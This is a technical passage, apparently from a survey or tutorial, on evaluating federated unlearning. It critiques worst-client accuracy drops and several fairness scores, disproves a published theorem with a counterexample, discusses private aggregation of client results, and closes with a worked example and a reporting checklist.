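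Lum and colleagues showed this failure for the variance between groups. In a simulation with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals missed the correct value in all 1,000 runs. On real census data, the usual intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often a model correctly identified high earners. After they corrected for both sources of noise, the data were compatible with no difference.

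### Confirming the worst client on new examples

The evaluator can also choose the worst client on one set of examples and measure its accuracy drop on another. With 100 examples per client, the evaluator would use 50 to find the client with the largest drop and the other 50 to measure that client's drop again. If unlearning has harmed no client, the second measurement will be zero on average, because the chance errors that made the client look worst in the first half do not carry over to the second.

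Splitting the examples makes the estimates less precise. With 50 examples, the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 4.5 points, and the evaluator is more likely to pick the wrong client. The confirmed drop therefore tends to be smaller than the largest true drop, while the original maximum tends to be larger. If the suspected client has more examples, collecting those would be better than splitting the old ones.

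Averaging over the worst 10% of clients makes the result depend less on a single lucky or unlucky test set, but it doesn't remove the bias. With 50 clients and no real harm, the five largest drops would still average 5.4 points. The average also understates serious harm to a single client. If one client truly loses 30 points and the other 49 lose nothing, the average would be only 6 points without noise. Reports should therefore include both the average and the maximum.

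Pooling test examples from similar clients reduces the noise more. With ten groups of five clients, each group has 500 examples, and the expected worst drop with no real change is only 2.2 points. However, a 30-point loss at one client would again shrink to 6 points in its group. Pooling works best when the evaluator groups clients by their similarity to the withdrawn client, because those in the most similar group are likely to lose accuracy together. The evaluator must form the groups before seeing the results.

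## Fairness scores and what they leave out

The worst-client drop describes a single client, and noise inflates it. Several papers instead combine the accuracy changes at all remaining clients into one fairness score. These scores are steadier than the worst-client drop, but they define fairness differently, and a method can do well on each of them while one client loses 30 percentage points.

### Local fairness: the same change for everyone

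Shao and colleagues measure how unevenly unlearning affects the remaining clients with a score they call local fairness, Q. Let c_i be the change in client i's error, f_i(w_u) − f_i(w_all), where w_all is again the best set of parameters for all the original clients. If c̄ is the average change, weighted by the clients' shares of the remaining data p′_i, then

Q = sum of p′_i · |c_i − c̄| over the remaining clients

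Their experiments use accuracy instead of error, so c_i is the client's accuracy drop in percentage points. They treat a lower Q as better because they worry that clients that lose much more accuracy than the others will leave and weaken the federation further.

If every client loses 20 points, Q is zero because each client's loss equals the average. If half the clients gain 10 points and the others don't change, Q is 5, although no client has lost accuracy.

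Q also barely reacts to one badly hit client. When a client with share p loses D points and the others lose nothing,

Q = 2p(1 − p) · D

With 100 equal clients, one of which loses 30 points, Q is only about 0.6. The weights reduce the effect of small clients even further. If the five invented clients in the worst-client example have the same shares of the training data as of the test examples, Q is 0.60 for the retrained model and 0.79 for the unlearned one, although client 5 loses 15 points more with unlearning. With equal weights, the two values would be 4.9 and 9.6, a much larger difference.

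On CIFAR-10, with clients 8 and 9 withdrawn, Shao and colleagues report a Q of 10.23 for retraining and 6.91 for their own method, which caps each client's loss. Their method therefore spread the changes about a third more evenly, but the worst-hit client did not necessarily lose less. If the eight remaining clients held equal amounts of data, the worst loss could be anywhere from 5.8 to 40.9 points above the average for retraining, and from 3.9 to 27.6 points above it for their method.

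The paper gives no spread between seeds for either value. It also reports a V of 0.42 points for this model, exactly the same as in its stability experiment, which removed a different set of clients with a different method. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Q has one advantage over the worst-client drop. With 100 test examples per client and 10% of answers flipping at random, a harmless method would get a Q of about 2.5. This figure hardly changes as the number of clients grows, whereas the worst-client drop keeps increasing.

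### A worse model with a better score

Wei and colleagues use the same idea but measure changes in error. They describe their score both as a deviation from the average and as a variance, so its values aren't comparable with Q. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which left. Accuracy is in percent and the fairness scores are in thousandths, where lower scores mean more even changes. The Fisher-based method uses Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's error is to each parameter. FedAU retrains only the network's last layer.

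| Model | Test accuracy, similar clients | Fairness score, similar clients | Fairness score, uneven clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.79 | 0.09 | 30.78 |
| FedMemPrune | 74.97 | 0.91 | 44.12 |
| Fisher-based | 68.13 | 1.23 | 219.91 |
| FedAU | 62.48 | 6.04 | 107.94 |
| Weight negation | 74.56 | 6.16 | 76.15 |

When clients hold similar data, damage to the model affects them all about equally, so a fairness score that measures evenness doesn't reflect it. In this setting, the Fisher-based method has the second-best fairness score of the seven unlearning methods tested, but its test accuracy is almost seven points below retraining. FedAU loses 12 points of accuracy and scores about the same as weight negation, which loses almost none.

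Retraining doesn't score zero either, so the target is the retrained model's score, as with forgetting. That score rises from 0.09 with similar clients to 30.78 with uneven ones. An unlearning method that scored 30 would be close to the target with uneven clients, but with similar clients the same score would mean it harmed some far more than others. On CIFAR-100 with similar clients, FedMemPrune scored 5.20 and retraining 6.46, with standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.81. The lower score doesn't make FedMemPrune fairer than retraining, especially since the difference is smaller than either standard deviation.

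Wei and colleagues say FedMemPrune scores well because it spares shared knowledge. The results for uneven clients fit this explanation but don't test it, because the score doesn't show whether the clients that lost the most were the ones with similar data.

### Two scores for personalised models

*pFedUL* combines its clients' after-to-before accuracy ratios, a_i, into two scores. With n remaining clients, the scores are

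Personalization Preservation Score = (a_1 + … + a_n) / n

Cross-client Fairness Index = 1 − √( [(a_1 − ā)² + … + (a_n − ā)²] / n )

where ā is the preservation score. The preservation score measures how much accuracy clients keep on average, and the fairness index measures how similar their ratios are.

A remaining client can lose accuracy even when the preservation score is 1.0, contrary to the paper's claim that this score means "no remaining client has experienced any performance degradation". If two clients start at 80% accuracy and one rises to 96% while the other falls to 64%, their ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average exactly 1.0. The fairness index would be 0.8, so a reader would notice the problem only by looking at both scores.

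The preservation score and the fairness index can both be high even when one client loses much of its accuracy. Suppose 18 of 19 remaining clients keep all their accuracy and the last loses 30% of its accuracy. The preservation score is then 0.984 and the fairness index 0.933. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, pFedUL scored 0.975 on preservation and 0.963 on fairness, and the best fairness index of any other unlearning method was 0.911. The hypothetical method would therefore have ranked first on preservation and second on fairness, despite the 30% loss for one client.

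In a test where the withdrawn client held over 80% of the examples of two rare classes, pFedUL scored 0.951 and 0.932. *pFedUL* takes the high fairness index as a sign that the remaining clients' accuracy on the rare classes did not fall disproportionately. But the same two scores would also result if 18 clients kept 96.7% of their accuracy and one kept 66%. In addition, the index uses each client's overall accuracy, which can stay high when a rare class disappears.

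The reported index is also hard to reconcile with the client-level ratios on CIFAR-10. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, which is 0.016 for pFedUL, so the index should be at least 0.984, but the paper reports 0.963. The ranges for gradient ascent and FedEraser imply indices of at least 0.91 and 0.95, but the reported values are 0.79 and 0.84. Averaging each client's ratio over the five runs before taking the range could explain part of the discrepancy, though the paper doesn't mention this.

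### A perfect score by definition

*pFedUL* gives retraining 1.0 on both scores by definition, because retraining produces the ideal reference model. But the formulas compare each client's accuracy before and after the withdrawal, and retraining also changes accuracy. In all 12 combinations of dataset and model design, the remaining clients' average accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points lower after retraining than in the original model.

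A fairness index of 1.0 would also require retraining to change every client's accuracy by the same proportion. It probably doesn't, given the Q of 10.23, the fairness score of 30.78 for uneven clients, and the losses of 5 to 11 points at the worst-hit clients in *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*. In those experiments, all clients shared one model. Retraining may affect clients more evenly when each has its own final layer, but that needs to be measured.

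The paper also compares pFedUL's score of 0.975, measured against the original model, with the unmeasured 1.0 it assigns to retraining, so the difference of 0.025 isn't the harm done by the method. Dividing each client's unlearned accuracy by its retrained accuracy would put both methods on the same baseline. Retraining would then score 1.0 by definition, and the ratios would express the excess drop in relative terms.

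*pFedUL* acknowledges three other weaknesses. When a client's initial accuracy is very low, a small change in accuracy can produce a large change in its ratio. Small test sets make the ratios noisy. The scores also give every client equal weight, which may not suit an operator who considers some clients more important.

The noise can be as large as the differences between methods. A harmless method would get a fairness index of about 0.96 if accuracy were 80%, each client had 100 test examples and 10% of answers flipped at random. Weighting clients equally is still an improvement on Q if the aim is to protect small clients.

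### Losses that match the data

*FedShard* starts from a different idea of fairness. Its method trains clients in small groups, called shards, and merges them in stages. When a client leaves, only the shards that contained it have to retrain, and the others reuse their saved models. The paper's score for performance fairness is

M_p = average over all clients of (x + y) · (1/x + 1/y)

where x is the accuracy a client's data lose through unlearning and y is how distinctive those data are, both rescaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. The product equals 2 + x/y + y/x. Its lowest value is 4, when x and y are equal, and it grows as they move apart.

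The server measures distinctiveness using the angle α between each client's update and the federation's overall update. The distance between two clients is the difference between their angles, and y is the distance to the closest remaining client.

If hospital C leaves, accuracy on its data should fall a long way if no other hospital has tuberculosis scans, but only a little if hospital D has the same kind. A remaining client is its own closest remaining client, so the formula gives it the lowest possible y, and it should lose as little accuracy as possible. If the formula excluded the client itself, a remaining hospital with rare data would oddly count as unfairly treated when it lost no accuracy.

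A method is fair under Q if it changes every client's accuracy equally, and under M_p if each client loses as much performance as the withdrawal justifies. The M_p criterion is close to what a comparison with retraining measures, and it also covers the clients that leave. The unchanged original model scores perfectly on Q and both pFedUL scores, but it scores badly on M_p if the withdrawn data were distinctive.

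The formula has two serious gaps. The angles don't record the direction of deviation, so two updates that deviate from the overall update by 40 degrees on opposite sides have a distance of zero, even though they may be 80 degrees apart. The rescaling also removes the size of the losses. A method that makes three clients lose 1, 2 and 3 points gets the same score as one that makes them lose 10, 20 and 30, provided the losses on the withdrawn data grow in proportion.

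*FedShard* proves this independence of size and lists it among the score's desirable properties. It also warns that M_p is meaningful only when methods run under identical settings. That precaution doesn't help here, because the two methods in the example could run under identical settings.

On CIFAR-10 with 512 clients, FedShard scored 6.08, retraining 6.35, FedEraser 9.78 and FedRecovery 19.06. Retraining scored well above the theoretical best of 4, so here too its score is a more sensible target than 4.

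### Departures that trigger departures

*FedShard* describes how an unfair loss can lead more clients to leave, which it calls cascaded leaving. If removing C lowers D's accuracy by 20 points, D may decide that the federation is no longer worth its effort. D's departure would remove the last tuberculosis scans and could in turn hurt other clients.

The researchers tested for this by simulating withdrawals at several levels of heterogeneity and counting how many other clients left afterwards. FedEraser and another approximate method, RapidRetrain, had high M_p scores and led more clients to leave. No other clients left under full retraining, FedShard or FATS (another method that retrains from saved models). Under the approximate methods, more clients left when the clients' data were more alike. The paper attributes this to the larger unfair losses these methods cause in that case, which is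 plausible because damage to shared knowledge affects every client that relies on it.

The experiment supports the concern that one careless removal can lead to others, but it is a simulation, and the number of departures depends on the rule for when clients leave. A real hospital might tolerate a large accuracy loss because it has no better model, or leave over a small one because of a contract. The link with M_p is also of limited use, because whether a hospital leaves presumably depends on how many points of accuracy it has lost, which M_p ignores. An operator worried about a cascade should count the clients whose losses exceed what they would accept.

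An attacker could also cause such losses on purpose. *FedShard* describes an attacker who has data similar to a victim's and asks the federation to forget it. A method prone to over-forgetting then damages the victim's results. The attack's reported precision was between 21% and 29% against three approximate methods and zero against full retraining, FATS and FedShard.

### Does forgetting conflict with fairness?

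Shao and colleagues claim that a federation can't always have both complete forgetting and an even spread of changes. Their Theorem 5.11 states that

2V + Q ≥ F(w*) − sum of p′_i · f_i(w_i)

where V is their verification metric, w* is the best set of parameters for the remaining clients together, and w_i is the best set for client i alone. The right-hand side is large when the remaining clients want very different models. If the theorem were true, V and Q could not both be small in such a federation.

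A one-parameter example disproves the theorem. Let two remaining clients have errors (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², let the withdrawn client have error w², and give all three equal weight. The average error is lowest at w = 0 both before and after the withdrawal. A model at w = 0 has therefore forgotten completely by this metric, and V is 0. No remaining client's error has changed, so Q is 0 too. But the lowest average error of the remaining clients is 1, and each could reach 0 alone, so the right-hand side is 1 and the theorem would require 0 ≥ 1.

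The mistake is in the appendix proof of the June 2024 version, which replaces the sum of the clients' individual minimum errors with their lowest joint error. The joint error is never smaller, so the replacement can raise the expression, while a lower bound needs a step that lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the replacement turns 0 into 1. Without the replacement, the argument yields only 2V + Q ≥ 0, which holds for any nonnegative V and Q. The inequality in the proof's last line also points the opposite way from the one in the theorem.

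A conflict can still exist for another reason, as in the four-client example used to explain the worst-client drop, where one of the three remaining clients resembles the withdrawn one.

| Model | V | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original, w = 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Retrained, w = 1/3 | 0 | 0.59 |

No model scores zero on both V and Q, because retraining raises the lookalike's error and lowers the other clients'. 2V + Q is smallest at the original model, where it equals 0.22, far below the theorem's 0.89. The conflict arises because the withdrawal affects the remaining clients unequally. In the counterexample, the remaining clients disagreed just as strongly, but there was no conflict because the withdrawal affected none of them.

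A lower Q than retraining's is therefore not necessarily an improvement. In the four-client example, the easiest way to lower Q is to move back towards the original model and forget less. This could partly explain the drop from 10.23 to 6.91 on CIFAR-10, and V is a poor check for it because V leaves out the withdrawn data.

### What to report beside the worst-client drop

Of these scores, Q adds the most information to the worst-client drop, provided that every client has equal weight and the evaluator also reports the average drop and the retrained model's Q. The fairness index measures much the same thing, but in ratios that are harder to interpret than percentage points. M_p is unsuitable because it ignores the size of the losses, but its underlying idea is worth keeping, and an evaluator can apply it more directly by listing each client's excess drop next to that client's similarity to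 the withdrawn client.

Suppose that in one federation of 100 clients, 30 lose 30 points of accuracy each and the other 70 lose nothing. In a second federation, one client loses 30 points and the other 99 lose about 8.8 each. Both have a worst drop of 30 points and an average drop of 9, but Q is 12.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The first federation's operator should look for something the 30 clients have in common, such as a disease that the withdrawn hospital also treated. In the second, the model has become worse for every client, and one client needs separate attention.

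## Running the evaluation and reporting it

To find out what 30 badly hit clients have in common, the operator needs results from each of them. A researcher running a simulation can calculate these directly because all the data is available. In a live federation, the server has the models but the data stays with the clients. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how this separation makes evaluation, a trivial step in ordinary machine learning, a problem in its own right.

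The server can measure resource use and parameter distances by itself. Each remaining client can measure its own accuracy drop and excess drop if the server sends it the original, unlearned and retrained models. Forgetting gaps, membership inference and relearning tests require the withdrawn data, which the client that withdrew it may have deleted or taken with it before the unlearned model is ready to test.

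### Who can test for forgetting

The departing client can run the tests itself before it leaves. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, the client announces that it is leaving, the server starts unlearning, and the client checks the shared model for several rounds. The federation has to agree on how long this may last. More rounds make the client more confident in the result, but they let it keep downloading a model it should no longer receive.

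That client compares the model before and after unlearning, which shows a change but not whether it is the right size. The server should therefore also send any retrained models it has, and the client can return counts of right and wrong answers by class. The client can't do this if it has gone offline, and the server has no way to check the counts if the client left in a dispute.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, designed a check that needs no data, for networks of drones and roadside devices that store their recordings only briefly. During training, each device commits to a hash (a short fingerprint) of every update it sends. Anyone can calculate the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts, so a departing device can confirm that the server subtracted its stored updates. The check added less than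 15 seconds. But it proves only that the subtraction happened, and the other devices' later updates still depend on a model that the departed device helped train.

Alternatively, the client can agree in advance to let the operator keep a random sample of its training examples until the evaluation is over, so that the operator can repeat the tests after the client has gone. But the sample has to leave the client, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and it can't include records that a patient has asked the hospital to erase. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. With 100 of hospital C's 1,500 scans, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about five points, and the most memorised 5% would be five scans.

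A rehearsal avoids most of these problems. Before any client asks to leave, the operator picks one that is staying and unlearns it from a copy of the model. That client still has all its data and can run every test as often as necessary. The results describe the method and the rehearsed withdrawal, so the operator should rehearse with clients similar to those that might leave. It makes sense to choose and tune the method in rehearsals, and to ask a client that really leaves for one short check before it goes.

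### Collecting the clients' scores privately

The remaining clients may not want to share their scores. If hospital D reports a 20-point drop just after the tuberculosis clinic leaves, the server's operator can guess that D has tuberculosis patients.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single cross-entropy score can reveal every label in a test set if an attacker chooses the predictions for that purpose. Suppose the attacker picks predictions for three scans so that a positive label adds 1 to the total loss for the first scan, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. An extra loss of 5 then means that the first and third scans are positive. The attacker has to control the prediction for each example, which is hard for a server that has never seen the hospital's scans. Still, clients have good reason to send counts of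 correct answers instead of exact losses.

With secure aggregation, the server gets the sum of the clients' reports but not the individual reports. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) explains that each client adds random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. In a simplified version, suppose that after unlearning, the model gives 4 fewer correct answers at hospital A, 2 more at B and 20 fewer at D, so the drops are 4, −2 and 20. With masks of 57, −31 and −26, the hospitals send 61, −33 and −6, which the server adds to get the true total drop of 22.

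That total gives the average drop but not the largest one. To approximate the largest, each client can put a 1 in the range that contains its drop and a 0 in every other range. The sums form a histogram, which might show the server that one of 50 clients lost more than 20 points, but not which one. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) describes another method, a series of secure averages that converges on a chosen quantile, such as the loss that 90% of clients stay below.

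Secure aggregation protects little in a small federation. If the server requests the total over clients A, B and D and then the total over A and B, it can subtract the second from the first to get D's score.

Sums also restrict which measures the server can calculate. If hospitals weight their accuracies by number of test scans, the average equals the accuracy on the pooled scans, but this doesn't hold for many other measures. Suppose two hospitals each test 100 scans. At the first, the model flags 90 as tuberculosis and is right about 81. At the second, it flags 10 and is right about 1. Precision, the share of flagged scans that do show tuberculosis, is 90% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The average is 50%, but the precision over the pooled scans is 82%.

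In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to 0.39 in weighted precision on CIFAR-10 with four clients. They propose that clients send quantities that add up correctly, which for precision would be the two counts it is calculated from. They also point out that some studies weight clients by size and others weight them equally, so a report has to state the weights.

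In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client reports only whether its loss is below a limit. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the statement is true without revealing anything else, and the server counts the valid proofs. On MNIST, a client took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to produce a proof, and the server took about 0.3 seconds to check it.

The prototype has a serious gap because its proof covers the comparison of the loss with the limit but not the calculation of the loss. A client could therefore enter a false loss and still produce a valid proof. The paper claims in its security analysis that clients can't do this, but it describes the gap in its list of limitations.

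For unlearning, each client would answer whether it has lost more than, say, 10 points of accuracy. The server in *ZKP-FedEval* can see which clients sent a proof. If the clients instead add up their yes-or-no answers through secure aggregation, the server learns only how many lost more than the limit. If the largest drop is between 0 and 64 points, six such questions, each halving the range, would locate it to within one point.

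Clients that want more protection can deliberately give the wrong answer some of the time. *Bit-efficient Numerical Aggregation and Stronger Privacy for Trust in Federated Analytics* (2021) uses this technique, called randomised response, because the server can correct the average for the known rate of wrong answers. Suppose each client tells the truth three times out of four. If 5 of 100 clients exceed the limit, the corrected count has a standard deviation of 8.7, which is larger than the true count and makes the result useless. If 500 of 10,000 clients exceed it, the standard deviation is 87, and the operator learns roughly how many clients have a problem.

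Adding noise to quantiles also works badly in small federations. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) shows that the error in the quantile's rank is proportional to 1/(εn), where n is the number of clients and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With the same ε, the error would be 50 times as large for 20 hospitals as for 1,000 phones. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode, 2022) works out such trade-offs for accuracy, precision and recall, which helps operators judge beforehand whether they have enough data.

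None of these methods shows the operator which client needs help. The operator can publish the limit and invite any client whose accuracy drop exceeds it to identify itself. A hospital that has lost 20 points has a good reason to do so.

### Choices that change the ranking

Even with complete data, an evaluator can change which method wins through the settings, the checkpoint and the amount of recovery training.

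Most unlearning methods have settings to tune. *UnAct* (2026) tests a method that weakens selected signals inside a network, and it chose every setting by how close the result came to a retrained model. If the final result is then scored against the same retrained model, the score partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 settings all match retraining on average, and chance shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. A setting picked in advance would differ from the retrained model's score by 1.6 points on average, but the closest of the 20 would differ by only about 0.12. A method with many settings would therefore look much better than an equally good one with none.

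*UnAct* also gives a rule for choosing settings without retraining. Among the settings with 0% accuracy on the removed class, it picks the one with the highest accuracy on the remaining data. This works for class removal because a retrained model never predicts a class it wasn't trained on. When a client is removed, the right accuracy might be 62%, and finding that number requires retraining.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) tuned all methods by the same rule without access to retraining, and used high accuracy on the remaining training data as a check. The unchanged original model also passes, so this check can't replace a test for forgetting.

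Comparing methods without tuning them is also unfair. According to *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), poor settings can severely degrade a method. The best settings also vary by dataset. In *UnAct*, the best value of one setting for SSD, a rival method, was 8, 15 and 50 on three datasets. The evaluator should tune every method with the same number of trials on a rehearsal withdrawal, then score it on a different withdrawal that has its own retrained models.

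The evaluator must next choose which checkpoint, or model saved during the run, to report. Karimian and colleagues report the one with the highest accuracy on clean validation data, without considering any measure of forgetting. This keeps the selection from biasing the forgetting scores, but it can favour a model that has forgotten too little. For example, if three checkpoints have validation accuracies of 84.4%, 84.1% and 83.8% and score 79%, 70% and 63% on the withdrawn data, where retraining gives 62%, the rule picks the first, which is the furthest from the retrained model's score.

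The rule does little harm when the data are corrupted, since forgetting them tends to raise clean accuracy. But it may hinder forgetting an honest client's data, which could be one reason f-FUM left so much of the membership signal in that test.

*Split Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule. It selects the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those that meet a condition on forgetting, and reports a failure if none does. For a withdrawn client, the condition should be a range around the retrained models' score, so that it also excludes checkpoints that forget too much.

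Recovery training can also determine which method scores best. Chen and Shu gave every method five rounds of it. Karimian and colleagues gave every method the same number of exchanges between server and clients, but caution that this doesn't equalise computation or the amount of data sent.

*Split Federated Unlearning* compares methods with very different training and communication budgets. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, SURE, the paper's own method, trained for up to 40 recovery rounds and sent 218 GB, while FedRecovery did no further training and sent 0.218 GB. SURE ended with 0.5% accuracy on the withdrawn data and FedRecovery with 57.7%. But no remaining client held the withdrawn class, so 40 rounds of ordinary training would probably have erased much of it from FedRecovery's model too. Measuring how much SURE's unlearning step contributed requires giving both methods the same recovery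 training.

### Averages that hide failure

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 devices and removed up to 40% of them. They measured the drop in the shared model's accuracy, the rise in its error and the number of rounds it took to recover. The largest accuracy drop was 1.3%, and the model recovered within two to four rounds.

These are good results for overall performance, but they don't show whether the model forgot the data or how much accuracy the worst-affected device lost. A server that unlearned nothing would have had an accuracy drop of zero. If the devices have test sets of equal size, 21 of them could lose 30 points each while the other 479 lost nothing, and the average drop would still be below 1.3 points. Quick recovery doesn't rule this out, because only 20 devices trained in each round, so at most 80 of the 500 took part in the four rounds of recovery.

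A different habit is to combine several measures into one score. Chen and colleagues compare each unlearned model with a retrained reference on four measures and average the absolute differences:

average gap = (|remaining| + |withdrawn| + |test| + |membership|) / 4

Suppose a method matches the reference on three measures but scores 16 points too high on the withdrawn data. Its average gap is 4 points, the same as for a method that is off by 4 points on every measure. The first method has clearly failed to forget, while the second might be within the baseline spread on all four measures.

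The paper contains a real example. The table gives differences from the reference in percentage points for two methods on CIFAR-100.

| Measure | SalUn | FedRecovery |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining data | −5.9 | −1.0 |
| Withdrawn data | −3.1 | +9.8 |
| Test set | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| Membership score | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Average gap | 3.47 | 3.48 |

SalUn's main problem is damage to the remaining clients, and FedRecovery's is too little forgetting, yet their scores are almost identical. The average also counts overall performance roughly twice, because accuracy on the remaining data and accuracy on the test set usually rise and fall together.

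Averaging over runs can hide a failure in the same way. When Chen and colleagues used FedCARE to remove a class from CIFAR-10, the model still recognised 15.5% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points over three runs, so in at least one run it must have recognised about a third of the class or more. FedCARE's average gap was only 4.97.

The reference can also be flawed. In split federated learning, the clients run the first layers of the network and a server runs the rest. In some of the tests, including the one in the table, both the unlearning method and the reference retraining could change only the clients' layers. On MNIST, this reference still recognised 97.0% of the withdrawn client's digits, which no remaining client had, while full retraining gave 0%. SURE also scored 97.0%, so its model had hardly forgotten anything, yet its average gap of 0.21 was the best of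 any method in that test. Chen and colleagues state that the restricted reference is no substitute for full retraining, but a reader who sees only the 0.21 would not know that the reference was restricted.

### A worked report

The following figures are invented. An evaluator has retrained five models without the withdrawn client and run each of three unlearning methods once. Accuracies are in percent and drops in percentage points.

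| Measure | Retrained | Tolerated | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, remaining clients | 84 | 82.5 to 85.5 | 85 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Accuracy, withdrawn data | 62 | 56 to 68 | 88 | 10 | 63 |
| Worst-client accuracy drop | 8 | up to 12.5 | 0 | 31 | 10 |
| Membership score (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.71 | not measured | 0.52 |

The evaluator set the tolerances before running any method. The retrained models' standard deviations were 0.5 points for the remaining clients, 2 points for the withdrawn data, 1.5 points for the worst drop and 0.01 for the membership score. With five retrained models, the multiplier k is 3.0, which gives the ranges in the table.

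A noisy baseline would produce wide tolerances, so the operator should also set the widest range it will accept. With only three retrained models and the same standard deviation, the range for the withdrawn data would run from 52% to 72%. If that is too wide to be useful, the evaluator needs to retrain more models with different seeds.

Method A has the best average, and no client loses accuracy. But it scores 26 points too high on the withdrawn data, and the membership attack works well against it. It has probably changed the original model very little, so the evaluator should reject it.

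Method B's average is only half a point below retraining, so it would pass if the report gave only that figure. However, it scores 52 points too low on the withdrawn data, which is severe over-forgetting. Its worst-hit client loses 31 points, at least 23 more than that client would have lost under retraining. The evaluator can reject Method B on these results without running a membership test.

Method C meets all four criteria, but the operator shouldn't accept it yet. The two-point difference between its worst accuracy drop and the worst drop under retraining is only a lower limit on how much more accuracy any one client loses under Method C, because the two worst drops may belong to different clients. The evaluator therefore needs each client's excess drop over retraining, with the number of test examples and an interval, since noise inflates the largest observed value.

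The evaluator should break down the 63% on the withdrawn data by class and by degree of memorisation, because too much forgetting in one group can cancel out too little in another. The membership result should include a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The evaluator should also repeat method C from several original models. Karimian and colleagues note that their standard deviations apply only to one fixed pretrained model, so little can be inferred from them about results with another.

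The table lacks columns for the original model, whose scores would show how much there was to forget, and for a control with the same recovery training but no unlearning step, which would show whether method C adds anything. The operator also needs to know what resources unlearning requires and what the results are when other clients withdraw, especially a client whose data resemble those of a client that stays.

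### What to put in the report

Evaluations can easily understate a method's resource use. FedRecovery's 0.218 GB figure excludes storage for the old updates it relies on, and encryption raised the traffic in Xu and colleagues' system from about 6 MB to 74 MB. The table lists what a reader needs to check an evaluation.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Test case | Which client withdrew and how the evaluator chose it; its share of the data and of each class; how the clients' data were divided |
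| Seeds | Number of original, retrained and unlearned models, and what varied between them |
| References | Original model, fully retrained model and further-trained control; tuning trials, checkpoint rule and recovery rounds for each method |
| Forgetting | Signed gap on the withdrawn data, overall and by group; membership AUC and true-positive rate at 1% false positives; who held the data |
| Stability | Accuracy on the remaining clients' held-out data against both references, with the weights |
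| Worst client | Largest drop and largest excess drop, with the client or group affected and its number of test examples |
| Uncertainty | Baseline spread, intervals, and the tolerances set beforehand |
| Cost | Time, computation, traffic and storage, including recovery, next to the cost of retraining |
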